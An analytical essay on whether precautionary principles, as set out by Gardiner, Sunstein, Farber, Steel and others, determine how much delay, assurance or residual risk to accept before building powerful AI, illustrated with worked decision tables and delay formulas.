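# Whether precautionary arguments about AI say how much delay or safety margin to buy

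## Three quantities a precautionary argument could fix

According to a precautionary argument, a possible catastrophe justifies protective action before anyone has established how probable it is. Diplomats have written versions of this argument into environmental agreements since the 1980s, and some writers now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies the precautionary principle of international law to the threat that AI may pose to human survival. The simplest version of the argument is that AI might cause a catastrophe, so its developers should slow down. This leaves open how much they should slow down, and anyone writing a law or deciding when a company may release a system needs either an amount or a rule for when the delay can end.

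### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The everyday version of the idea is "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from past failures, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts. Regulators often disregarded early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had yet proved the causal link. By the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

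Two formulations of the precautionary principle have become standard, and neither specifies a quantity. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it calls for action. It says people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to carry on the activity.

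Cost-benefit analysis, the usual alternative to precautionary arguments, produces a quantity. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, puts a money value on each (often by asking what people would pay for a benefit or accept as compensation for a loss), multiplies each value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Protection is worth buying as long as the next unit of it prevents more expected harm than it costs. If each month of delay costs eight billion dollars, the analyst recommends waiting until another month would prevent less than eight billion dollars' worth of expected harm.

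The cost-benefit calculation needs probabilities, but defenders of precaution are chiefly concerned with situations where people know the possible outcomes and cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, quote the journalist Michael Pollan's complaint that analysts leave whatever they cannot quantify out of their equations, so technologies go forward because no harm can be measured. Some authors have proposed decision rules that do without probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, or the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, which reserves special precautions for catastrophes of unknown probability. But anyone who gives up the cost-benefit calculation needs another way to decide where precaution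 should stop.

### Delay, assurance and residual risk

Call the amount of protection that a precaution buys its margin. For AI there are three things the margin could measure.

*Delay* is how much later development or deployment happens than it otherwise would have. A government could impose it through a pause, which halts work on more capable systems, or through pacing, which only slows the growth of capabilities.

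*Assurance* is the strength of the evidence for safety required before going ahead. The Wingspread statement specifies who must produce this evidence but not how much is enough. Critics have sometimes read such requirements as demanding absolute proof of safety, which is impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because the developer has to prove safety only up to a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

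*Residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe that remains when development or deployment goes ahead, and it will not be zero. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which set out how the European Union would apply the principle, rules out measures that aim at zero risk, on the ground that zero risk rarely exists.

All three quantities appear, under other names, in the work of the philosopher Christian Munthe. His *Precautionary Principle* (2020) states the core idea as a reason to ensure that nobody undertakes a potentially very harmful activity unless someone has shown that it does not impose risks that are too serious. This covers both assurance ("shown") and residual risk ("too serious"). Munthe adds that standard decision theory and ethics have had difficulty with the question of "when, and how much, to delay a decision"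 to learn more.

### Three tests of determinacy

Whether a precautionary argument fixes any of these margins depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Direction: does the argument settle which way to move?
2. Stopping point: does it settle when to stop?
3. Source: does the stopping point follow from the principle itself, or from a value or an estimate that someone has added to it?

Even the direction of a precaution needs an argument. The philosopher Neil Manson, whose work Turner and Hartzell build on, objected that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the mere possibility that the precaution will itself end in catastrophe is enough to forbid it. Pascal's wager faces a parallel objection, since a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest is just as possible as one who punishes unbelief. The objection also applies to precautions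 against AI. Munthe (2015), in *The Price of Precaution*, lists AI among the technologies that people may need to prevent other extreme risks, so that halting it "may itself impose extreme risk". An argument for slowing down therefore has to show that the danger of going ahead is more credible, or worse, than the danger of slowing down.

Hans Jonas, the German philosopher behind one early version of the precautionary principle, proposed giving the prophecy of doom greater heed than the prophecy of bliss. Turner and Hartzell remark that he never explains how much greater.

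Toxicology has both a direction and a stopping point, and it shows why the source of the stopping point matters. To set an acceptable dose of a chemical for humans, regulators take the dose found acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. That number comes from estimates of how much species differ and how much individuals differ within a species, plus a convention about how much to allow for the unknown, not from the principle "better safe than sorry". AI regulators have no comparable starting dose.

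A stopping point can be a condition rather than a date. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a precautionary measure stays in force as long as the scientific data remain inadequate and the risk remains "too high to be imposed on society". This is a proper stopping rule because it ties the length of the measure to the growth of knowledge. The rule does not set the acceptable level of risk, which the Commission treats as an "eminently political" matter. Relying on a political judgment for the stopping point does not weaken a precautionary argument, provided that readers can see that judgment and dispute it.

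### Why a target for risk does not fix a delay

Suppose that deploying a powerful AI system today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a government will allow deployment once the risk is down to 1 percent. How long must everyone wait? That depends on the rate of safety progress, the proportion by which safety work lowers the risk in a given time. If the work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls to 10 percent after one year, 5 after two and 2.5 after three, and it reaches 1 percent after about 4.3 years. If the work removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the wait is about 28 years. In general, with p for the share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes,

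delay in years = ln(starting risk ÷ target) ÷ −ln(1 − p).

The same formula gives the delay for other targets, again from a starting risk of 20 percent:

| Target for residual risk | Delay if half the risk goes each year | Delay if a tenth goes each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.0 years | 13.2 years |
| 1 percent | 4.3 years | 28.4 years |
| 0.1 percent | 7.6 years | 50.3 years |

So a target for residual risk determines a delay only when combined with a starting risk and a rate of safety progress. The delay depends heavily on that rate, which is also the number people know least about. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might slow an AI developer, Gan (2026) observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The formula also optimistically assumes that progress never stalls. If safety work could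 not push the risk below 2 percent, no delay would meet a target of 1 percent.

Assurance matters when the regulator doesn't know the rate. Suppose the risk falls by either a half or a tenth each year, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely. A delay of 4.3 years then leaves a risk of 1 percent at the faster rate and about 12.7 percent at the slower one, an average of nearly 7 percent. Bringing the average down to 1 percent takes about 22 years, and being sure of 1 percent at either rate takes 28. These calculations share the same target and differ only in how sure the regulator insists on being that the system meets it. Evidence can also replace some of the delay. After one year the risk will be either 10 or 18 percent, and a regulator with tests good enough to tell these apart could let the system go ahead after 4.3 years if the rate is the faster one.

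The 1 percent target itself still needs a reason. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to some 80 million deaths in expectation, which no regulator of aircraft or medicines would accept. By the table, a stricter target of 0.1 percent would add 3.3 years of waiting at the fast rate and 22 at the slow one, and during those years people would go without whatever good the technology would have done them. Settling on 1 percent therefore means judging that the extra safety is not worth the extra wait. That is a cost-benefit judgment, whether or not the person making it would call it one. Bostrom (2026) makes the judgment explicitly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His model has no risk target, and it finds the best delay by weighing the fall in AI risk during the wait against the number of people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

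### The indeterminacy critique

Turner and Hartzell give a clear statement of the indeterminacy critique, the objection that a precautionary principle favours caution without settling how much. They start from the Wingspread wording, which sets no upper limit on precautions, and try to repair it. After any set of precautions, one can nearly always think of another that would slightly lower the likelihood or severity of the harm, a problem they call precautionary excess. The natural repair is to require only cost-effective precautions, as the Rio Declaration does. But to know which precautions are cost-effective, one has to know what they cost and how well they work, and the principle was supposed to help people who lack that kind of knowledge. The less evidence of danger is needed for the principle to apply, the less anyone will know about which precaution to choose. Turner and Hartzell suspect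 that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that it may do well as a banner for people who share a concern for the environment and a distrust of economists' methods, but not as a way to decide particular cases.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has gone furthest in supplying what the critics found missing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel starts with a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm to avoid. He then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice, so that the principle doesn't also condemn the precaution it recommends. He chooses the cheapest of the remaining precautions, which may range from further study to an outright ban. This answers part of the critique, because finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed target takes some knowledge of costs and effects but doesn't require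 anyone to put a monetary value on the catastrophe. A principle can therefore be cost-effective without becoming cost-benefit analysis. However, the procedure doesn't supply the safety target, so someone has to set it beforehand.

Other defenders reply that the critics mistake a principle for a rule. A rule attaches a definite consequence to definite conditions, whereas a principle states an obligation that people must work out case by case. In the economist Alan Randall's general form, if a threat is graver than some level T and the evidence for it passes some level E, the response should be stronger than some level R. The reply is fair, but in making it the defenders concede the point about amounts, since the general form gives no values for E, T and R.

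Munthe concedes this more openly. In the 2015 lecture on the price of precaution, Munthe says there is good reason to care about extreme risks and "the problem is how much". Munthe argues that recklessness is morally bad, but precaution also has moral drawbacks because it forgoes benefits and creates new risks, so a sound principle has to strike an acceptable balance between the two. Munthe describes a scale from extreme lack of precaution to extreme precaution, with risk neutrality somewhere between them. Risk neutrality gives equal weight to a possible harm and a possible benefit of equal expected size. Munthe places responsible decisions between risk neutrality and extreme precaution. If Munthe is right, nobody may take less care than a straightforward weighing of expected harms and benefits would recommend, but this minimum leaves a wide range of precaution above it.

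Two people could agree that society should take precautions against a credible AI catastrophe before anyone has established its probability, and still want very different delays. Say both put the present risk at 20 percent. The first expects so much good from AI that a risk only slightly lower seems worth running, and asks for two weeks of final checks. Even if safety work removes half the risk each year, two weeks would lower it only to about 19.5 percent. The second will not go ahead above 1 percent, believes that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and asks for thirty years to be on the safe side. Both requests are consistent with the principle. The two would have to argue about how fast safety research works, how much risk is tolerable and what the world loses by waiting, and the principle doesn't support either side on any of these questions.

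## What worst-case decision rules say about amount

Maximin and the anti-catastrophe principle are two of several decision rules that don't use probabilities. Applying all of these rules to one choice is the easiest way to see whether they yield an amount.

Suppose a government decides whether and when anyone may build a powerful AI system. It can allow the system now, in two years, in ten years or never. The table below uses invented scores, with 0 for a world without the system, 100 for a world where people build it now and it works out well, and −1,000 for human extinction. Each year of waiting takes two points off the good outcome, because people go without the benefits for longer. Extinction remains possible no matter when people build the system.

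| Option | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 |
| Wait 2 years | 96 | −1,000 |
| Wait 10 years | 80 | −1,000 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

### Maximin

Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases, which are in the last column. Never building ranks first because its worst case is 0, while every other option's is −1,000. Building now, waiting two years and waiting ten years all tie, so maximin gives a government that intends to build the system eventually no guidance on when to do so.

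The size of the benefits makes no difference to maximin, which uses only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The 100 could become a million without changing the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how odd this can look with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the 15 is almost certain.

The verdict for never building also depends on humanity being safe without AI. If a pandemic, a war or an asteroid could end humanity, the worst case of never building is −1,000 too, and all four options tie under maximin. Decision theorists sometimes break such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. In this table those are the best cases, so a government that breaks the tie this way should build now.

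Maximin sets no limit on delay even if extinction in ten years is less bad than extinction tomorrow because everybody alive gets ten more years. It would then favour waiting ten years over waiting two, and for the same reason it would favour fifty over ten.

A rival rule, minimax regret, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. If the AI turns out to be safe, a government that never built it has a regret of 100 points. If the AI turns out to be lethal, a government that built it at any date has a regret of 1,000. Minimax regret therefore also selects never building. But suppose humanity might die out from some other cause that AI would have prevented. Never building then carries a possible regret of 1,100 and becomes the worst option, while the three options that end in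 building stay tied at 1,000, so minimax regret, like maximin, does not select a date. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of precaution disagree about which rule to adopt. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, and Hansson prefers maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst case.

### What a finite delay requires

The table leaves out the reason most people would give for waiting, which is that safety work makes AI less dangerous. Suppose experts cannot say how likely extinction is but can agree on an upper limit for its probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, calls this bounded uncertainty, as distinct from pure Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can even give a range. If the limit is 20 percent today, a cautious government can score each option by its expected value with the risk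 set at the limit. Building now scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. The other scores depend on how fast safety work lowers the limit.

| Option | Score if the limit halves each year | Score if the limit falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | −120 | −120 |
| Wait 2 years | 41 | −82 |
| Wait 10 years | 80 | 5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

Waiting ten years is the best of the four options at either rate. If the government can choose any length of delay, the best delay is about 6 years at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

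This result depends on both the falling limit and the benefits lost by waiting. If waiting lost no benefits, every further year would improve the score, and the government should wait as long as it can. If the limit never fell, waiting would only lose benefits, so the best choice would be either building now or never building, depending on how high the limit was. The result also depends on a figure for how bad extinction is compared with a year's delay. Changing that figure from −1,000 to −10,000 lengthens the best delay at the faster rate from 6 years to a little over 9, and at the slower rate it makes never building the best option. A government that supplies all these figures gets an amount of delay, but it is then doing a cost-benefit calculation with a pessimistic estimate of the risk.

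### Gardiner's conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous, thought the rule suitable only in special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). On Gardiner's version, people should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
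- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threat is credible.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Anyone with no idea of the odds would choose the second.

The condition about gains makes the principle depend on how much a precaution gives up. Never building forgoes 100 points in the table, and whoever applies the principle has to decide whether that is a little or a lot. Gardiner thinks that climate policy meets the condition, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, because following maximin on climate would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty. They apply the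 same condition but judge the costs differently. On AI, Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". If that is right, Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to AI.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the principle could apply to AI however large the benefits. But a government that lets no gain outweigh extinction has no reason to end the delay while any chance of extinction remains.

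Even where the conditions hold, they never determine whether a delay should last two years or ten. One of Gardiner's conditions, as Steel lists them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, is that the precaution must assure people of avoiding the catastrophe. Of the options in the table, only never building does that, and only if nothing else threatens humanity. Similarly, in Gardiner's everyday example of buying insurance, the principle may require a homeowner to insure a house without determining how much cover to buy.

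Steel's main criticism is that Gardiner has chosen an easy case. When a precaution costs almost nothing and is sure to work, many decision rules recommend it, including rules that disagree with maximin in other cases. Their agreement therefore doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also objects to treating Gardiner's principle as a midpoint between weaker and stronger ones, because precautionary practices are too diverse to rank on one scale of strength. Delay can be measured on a single scale, in years, but the principle doesn't determine how many years to choose.

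Some writers leave out cost. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses a version of the principle by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people should either take precautions or not carry out the activity when its conditions hold. Aven doesn't limit this to cost-effective precautions. Leaving out cost avoids a disputed judgment, but it also removes the most obvious reason to prefer a shorter delay to a longer one.

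### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but wants to keep a narrow version of it, the anti-catastrophe principle. He sets it out in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, where he says that regulators who have no probabilities "might well do best to follow maximin". The chapter also discusses margins of safety, but Sunstein offers them for risks that give special reasons for concern without being potentially catastrophic. The anti-catastrophe principle therefore specifies no margin of safety against catastrophes. In the book, Sunstein pairs the principle with close attention to costs and benefits.

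A later article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), gives Sunstein's reasons for special precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. And some catastrophes have no known probability. The first two are reasons to do what a proper cost-benefit analysis would have recommended anyway, so that analysis would determine how much precaution to take. Only the third is a reason to use a different rule.

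Sunstein returns to that point in the 2024 article and defends maximin against several objections. Economists have objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Sunstein answers that this objection presupposes probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. Others, including Milton Friedman, deny that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, which doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He takes more seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and agrees that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

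Where there is a range, Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which means checking whether a measure would be worthwhile across the whole range. In the table, building now beats never building as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A regulator who knows only that the risk lies between 10 and 30 percent can therefore reject building now, but a range of 1 to 30 percent doesn't settle the choice because it includes values on both sides of 9 percent.

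For pure uncertainty, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what following maximin would lose. He compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance if it is a matter of life and death. Sunstein himself says this is a rough form of cost-benefit analysis. It requires judgments of how much better or worse one outcome is than another, though not probabilities.

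Costs also matter because there may be many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand hazards of unknown probability, each of which it could eliminate at a high price. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on one of them and have nothing left for an ordinary disaster with a 90 percent chance of occurring. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the difference between the worst cases is very large, the options offer similar gains, and following the rule doesn't require extremely large sacrifices. The choice between building AI and never building it meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

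In the hardest cases, Sunstein writes, people have to make a judgment, and "Nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment." He still thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example. He adds, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." He clearly favors more precaution, but accepts in advance that nobody will know when precautions have become excessive.

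### Farber's weighted rule

The legal scholar Daniel Farber wanted a rule that considers the best case as well as the worst. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes what he calls the α-precautionary principle. A decision-maker answers three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should one be in balancing them? The answer to the question about pessimism is a number, α, between 0 and 1. The worst case gets the weight α and the best case gets the rest:

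score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

When α is 1, the rule is maximin. In the four-option table, building now scores 100 − 1,100α and never building scores 0, so building now wins if α is below 1/11 and never building wins if it is above. Waiting two or ten years always loses to building now, because it has the same worst case and a smaller best case. If the government believes that some other catastrophe could end humanity, never building also loses to building now, which then wins for every α below 1.

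The switching point of 1/11 is the same as in the breakeven analysis because, with one good outcome and one bad one, α weights the bad outcome exactly as its probability would. Farber presents α as a measure of optimism or pessimism, which people can choose without claiming to know the odds. Still, a government that sets α at 0.1 will make the same choice in this table as one that believes the risk is 10 percent.

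Farber also applies the rule to rival models of the same problem, weighting the most pessimistic model by α and the most optimistic by 1 − α. This can produce a finite delay. Suppose the 20 percent risk halves each year in one model and falls by a tenth each year in another, and nobody can say which is right. With the same payoffs as before, the best delay depends on α as follows.

| α (weight on the slower model) | Best delay |
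|---|---|
| 0 | about 6 years |
| 0.1 | about 7 years |
| 0.5 | about 17 years |
| 1 | about 23 years |

Farber doesn't derive a value for α. He suggests that a government oversight office could set benchmark values, and that experiments on how people handle unknown odds, or officials' experience, might narrow the range. He sees an advantage in a rule that shows this value judgment to politicians instead of hiding it in experts' technical work. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends principles that likewise give the worst case more attention but not all of it, and anyone who adopts one has to decide how much more.

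When the worst case is large enough, the choice of α matters less. In Farber's climate example, a decision-maker with α at 0.5 who faces a worst-case loss of $1 trillion should be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid it. Farber also considers a very optimistic decision-maker, with α at 0.01, who thinks warming might even bring a benefit of $1 trillion. If the worst case is the collapse of civilisation, valued at $1,000 trillion, the expected loss under the rule is still about $9 trillion. This result depends heavily on the value given to the worst case. Farber takes that value from an estimate of 10¹⁶ dollars, but 10¹⁶ dollars is $10,000 trillion, which raises the expected loss to about $99 trillion.

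Farber considers such precision unnecessary for climate change because any plausible calculation recommends more precaution than politicians will accept. The right policy is therefore the most stringent one that is politically feasible, and political feasibility determines the amount. For nanotechnology, which might bring very large benefits, Farber recommends only research into health and safety and restrictions on uses that expose the public until more is known, with no attempt to stop development. AI resembles climate change in its worst case and nanotechnology in its best case, so a decision-maker cannot assume the rule will give the same answer for AI at most values of α.

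### Paying to keep the choice open

In the table, never building is permanent. In practice, a government can wait and decide later, but it cannot reverse extinction. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases a separate principle on this asymmetry, under which regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

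An option differs from a plain delay because its value comes from what people learn while they hold it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI system is lethal, and two years of study would reveal for certain whether it is. Building now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting two years lowers the value of the good outcome by four points, to 96. If people then build only if the study finds the system safe, the expected value is 0.95 × 96 = 91.2, so waiting is clearly better than building now.

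This gives a stopping point, because the wait ends when the answer arrives. It also limits how long the wait should be. If the system has a 5 percent chance of being lethal, the government should be willing to wait up to 26 years for the answer, and if the chance is 1 percent, up to 5 years. A study that could not tell safe systems from lethal ones would justify no wait.

But calculating the longest worthwhile wait requires the probability that the system is lethal, and Sunstein recommends buying the option precisely when regulators lack that kind of information. He notices a similar difficulty for regulators considering whether to postpone a rule until they have better data. In principle they should weigh the costs and benefits of the delay, but the lack of information that gives them a reason to wait probably also makes that calculation impossible. A government that cannot work out what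 the option is worth could renew it every year, since there will nearly always be more to learn.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people whose disease AI would have cured. The concept of irreversible harm is not precise enough to settle whether it excludes these deaths by covering only very large harms, or only those from which the world cannot recover. In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson observes that Steel seems to use "irreversible damage" for damage from which recovery takes a long time, and asks how long is too long.

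### Steel's requirement of proportionality

The best reply to the indeterminacy critique is that a precautionary principle also limits what it can justify. European regulators and international lawyers call this limit proportionality, meaning that the strength of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel thinks this is too vague and defines proportionality by two tests already in his procedure. *Consistency* excludes any precaution that the same version of the principle also rules out, and *efficiency* favours the least costly of those that remain.

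Consistency deals with precautions that defeat their own purpose. Other defenders of the principle had hoped to do this by ignoring any threat whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. Steel points out that evidence of a precaution's harmful effects may also pass the threshold, and the principle would then recommend both for and against the precaution. His test compares the original threat with the precaution's harmful effects under the same standard of evidence. The principle cannot justify an action if no version of it can consistently recommend that action. Steel offers the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

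Applying the precautionary principle consistently might rule out never building, one of the four options in the table. Suppose the standard of evidence is a scientifically plausible mechanism, and someone describes one by which a world without AI succumbs to a pandemic. The principle would then rule out never building as well as recommend it. The government could avoid this by adopting a stricter standard that the danger from AI meets and the danger from the pandemic does not. If no such standard exists, the principle supports neither side. How much delay the principle can consistently recommend depends on the evidence about the dangers of delay, which people can at least investigate.

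Efficiency then rules out needless delay. In a hypothetical case, the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, never building passes the consistency test, and the most efficient option is the one that gives up the fewest benefits.

| Safety target | Options that meet it | Cheapest of these |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | all four | build now |
| 5 percent | wait 2 years, wait 10 years, never build | wait 2 years |
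| 1 percent | wait 10 years, never build | wait 10 years |
| zero | never build | never build |

For any given target, proportionality selects a single option, which maximin and Gardiner's principle cannot do. It also addresses the worry that there is always one more precaution to take, because a delay longer than the target needs would fail the efficiency test. But each of the four options is the right one for some target. Earlier, one person wanted two weeks of final checks and another wanted thirty years to get the risk below 1 percent. On the second person's assumptions, the efficiency test would reduce the thirty years to about 28. It would not change the two weeks if the first person's target is 19.5 percent.

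Steel does not claim that the general principle sets the target. His most basic rule is much like the Rio Declaration's, and he says it doesn't indicate whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water. It only excludes decision procedures that scientific uncertainty would paralyse. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that Steel proves a uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of the principle, yet concludes that the proposal is not a "ready-to-use decision rule" that people could apply without value judgments. Under the version Steel favours for catastrophes, as Boyer quotes it, people should phase out or "significantly" restrict the activity. For AI, that wording could cover either a ten-year wait or a permanent ban.

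The word "catastrophe" leaves room for judgment too. Steel argues that climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people might suffer severe harm, whereas an effective carbon tax would not be, since it would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050. Manson asks how to compare a catastrophe for health with a catastrophe for the economy, and finds no answer in the book. The same question arises in comparing extinction through AI with decades of forgone medicine and economic growth. If the forgone benefits count as a catastrophe, the test of consistency can rule out a long delay. Otherwise, they matter only for choosing the way to reach the target that sacrifices the least.

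A principle could avoid that comparison by weighing catastrophes only against each other. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) develops a version of this idea using lexical utilities, which rank avoiding catastrophe above any amount of ordinary goods, and works out how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks. Such an approach can yield a finite delay for AI even when ordinary benefits get no weight. Suppose that other causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that a safe AI system would end that danger. The delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival is then about 7 years if safety work halves the 20 percent risk each year, and about 29 years if it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. This calculation doesn't require a value for a year without AI, but it does require probabilities for both dangers, and Gardiner, Sunstein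 and Farber proposed their rules for cases where nobody has them.

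## Precautionary arguments about AI in philosophy and law

Philosophers and lawyers have applied precaution to AI for about twenty years. Most use it to argue that governments may restrict AI, must regulate it, or should at least listen to people who fear it. Hardly any use it to set a date or a level of risk, so when they recommend a measure, they usually need another argument to determine its size.

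### Restrictions that might themselves end in catastrophe

The philosopher Steve Clarke doubts that catastrophic scenarios can justify restricting research in fields such as AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Like Manson, he argues that a principle strong enough to forbid the research would also forbid the restriction. A weaker version, such as the Rio Declaration's, avoids this contradiction only because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any restriction. In *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, Clarke (2009) accepts that Gardiner's maximin version escapes the paradox, but it applies to far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution have in mind. If Clarke is right, the principle usually can't settle whether to restrict AI, let alone how much.

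The paradox is most serious for large precautions. It is easy to imagine how a thirty-year ban on AI research could leave humanity without a defence against some other disaster, but much harder to imagine how a duty to report safety tests could do so. A strong precautionary principle might therefore require small precautions without contradicting itself, although someone would still have to judge which precautions are small enough.

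### A threshold for paying attention

The philosopher Huw Price argues against dismissing catastrophic AI risk, which is a weaker demand than a restriction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already follow this rule when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a threat to eight billion people would be an extremely serious mistake, so Price puts a heavy burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. He argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise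 to rule out the threat, but he doesn't claim that it is real.

Clarke's objection does not defeat the rule, because a society can study both the danger of AI and the danger of doing without it, even though it cannot both build a system and not build it.

For the same reason, the rule does not settle when to go ahead. Price's own example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, the forecast was for freezing temperatures, and engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. Lawrence Mulloy, a shuttle manager, asked whether they wanted him to launch in April. NASA went ahead, the seals failed and seven people died. It was fair to ask how long to wait, and in this case the delay could have ended on the first warm day, because the danger came from the cold. People who take the warnings about AI seriously face the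 same question, but they have no comparable way to measure when the danger has passed.

Price does suggest an acceptable level of risk. NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100 launches. For a safer standard, Price turns to airlines, which have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He offers this figure as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, and concludes that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But the acceptable level of risk and the bar for taking a risk seriously are separate thresholds, because a risk can be high enough to investigate without being high enough to be a reason to stop.

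A risk of 1 in 10 million is a very demanding threshold for going ahead. Safety work that halves the risk each year would take about 21 years to bring it down from 20 percent to that level, and safety work that cuts it by a tenth each year would take about 138 years.

Price's rule requires the threshold to fall as the harm grows but doesn't specify how fast, so the figure does not follow from it. Suppose the threshold falls in proportion to the harm, so that a failure a thousand times worse must be a thousand times less likely. If an air accident kills a hundred people, the equivalent bound for a failure that kills eight billion is about 1 in 800 trillion, and nobody could show that a risk was that small. The airline figure already includes a cost-benefit judgment, because it reflects the risk passengers accept in return for travel.

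The risk the bound allows also depends on what counts as a flight. If a flight is the release of a new model and companies release a hundred a year, the bound allows a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe a year. If a flight is a single conversation and people hold a billion a day, the bound allows a hundred catastrophes a day.

### One decision or the whole series

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh finds the same ambiguity in the precautionary principle, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Roughly, the principle forbids choosing a policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. It doesn't specify whether to apply that test to each decision about AI or to all of them together, a problem she takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Her paper comments on an article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who start by assuming that powerful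 AI will destroy humanity and ask what might prevent it. One possibility is a ban, and Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead politicians to adopt one.

Suppose the threshold is a 1 percent risk of extinction and each new model adds 0.2 percent. A regulator who judges the models one at a time, or even five at a time, will approve all of them, but one who judges them ten at a time will find a risk of about 2 percent and refuse. Over a hundred models, the risk comes to about 18 percent. The threshold is also vague, so no single release seems to cross it.

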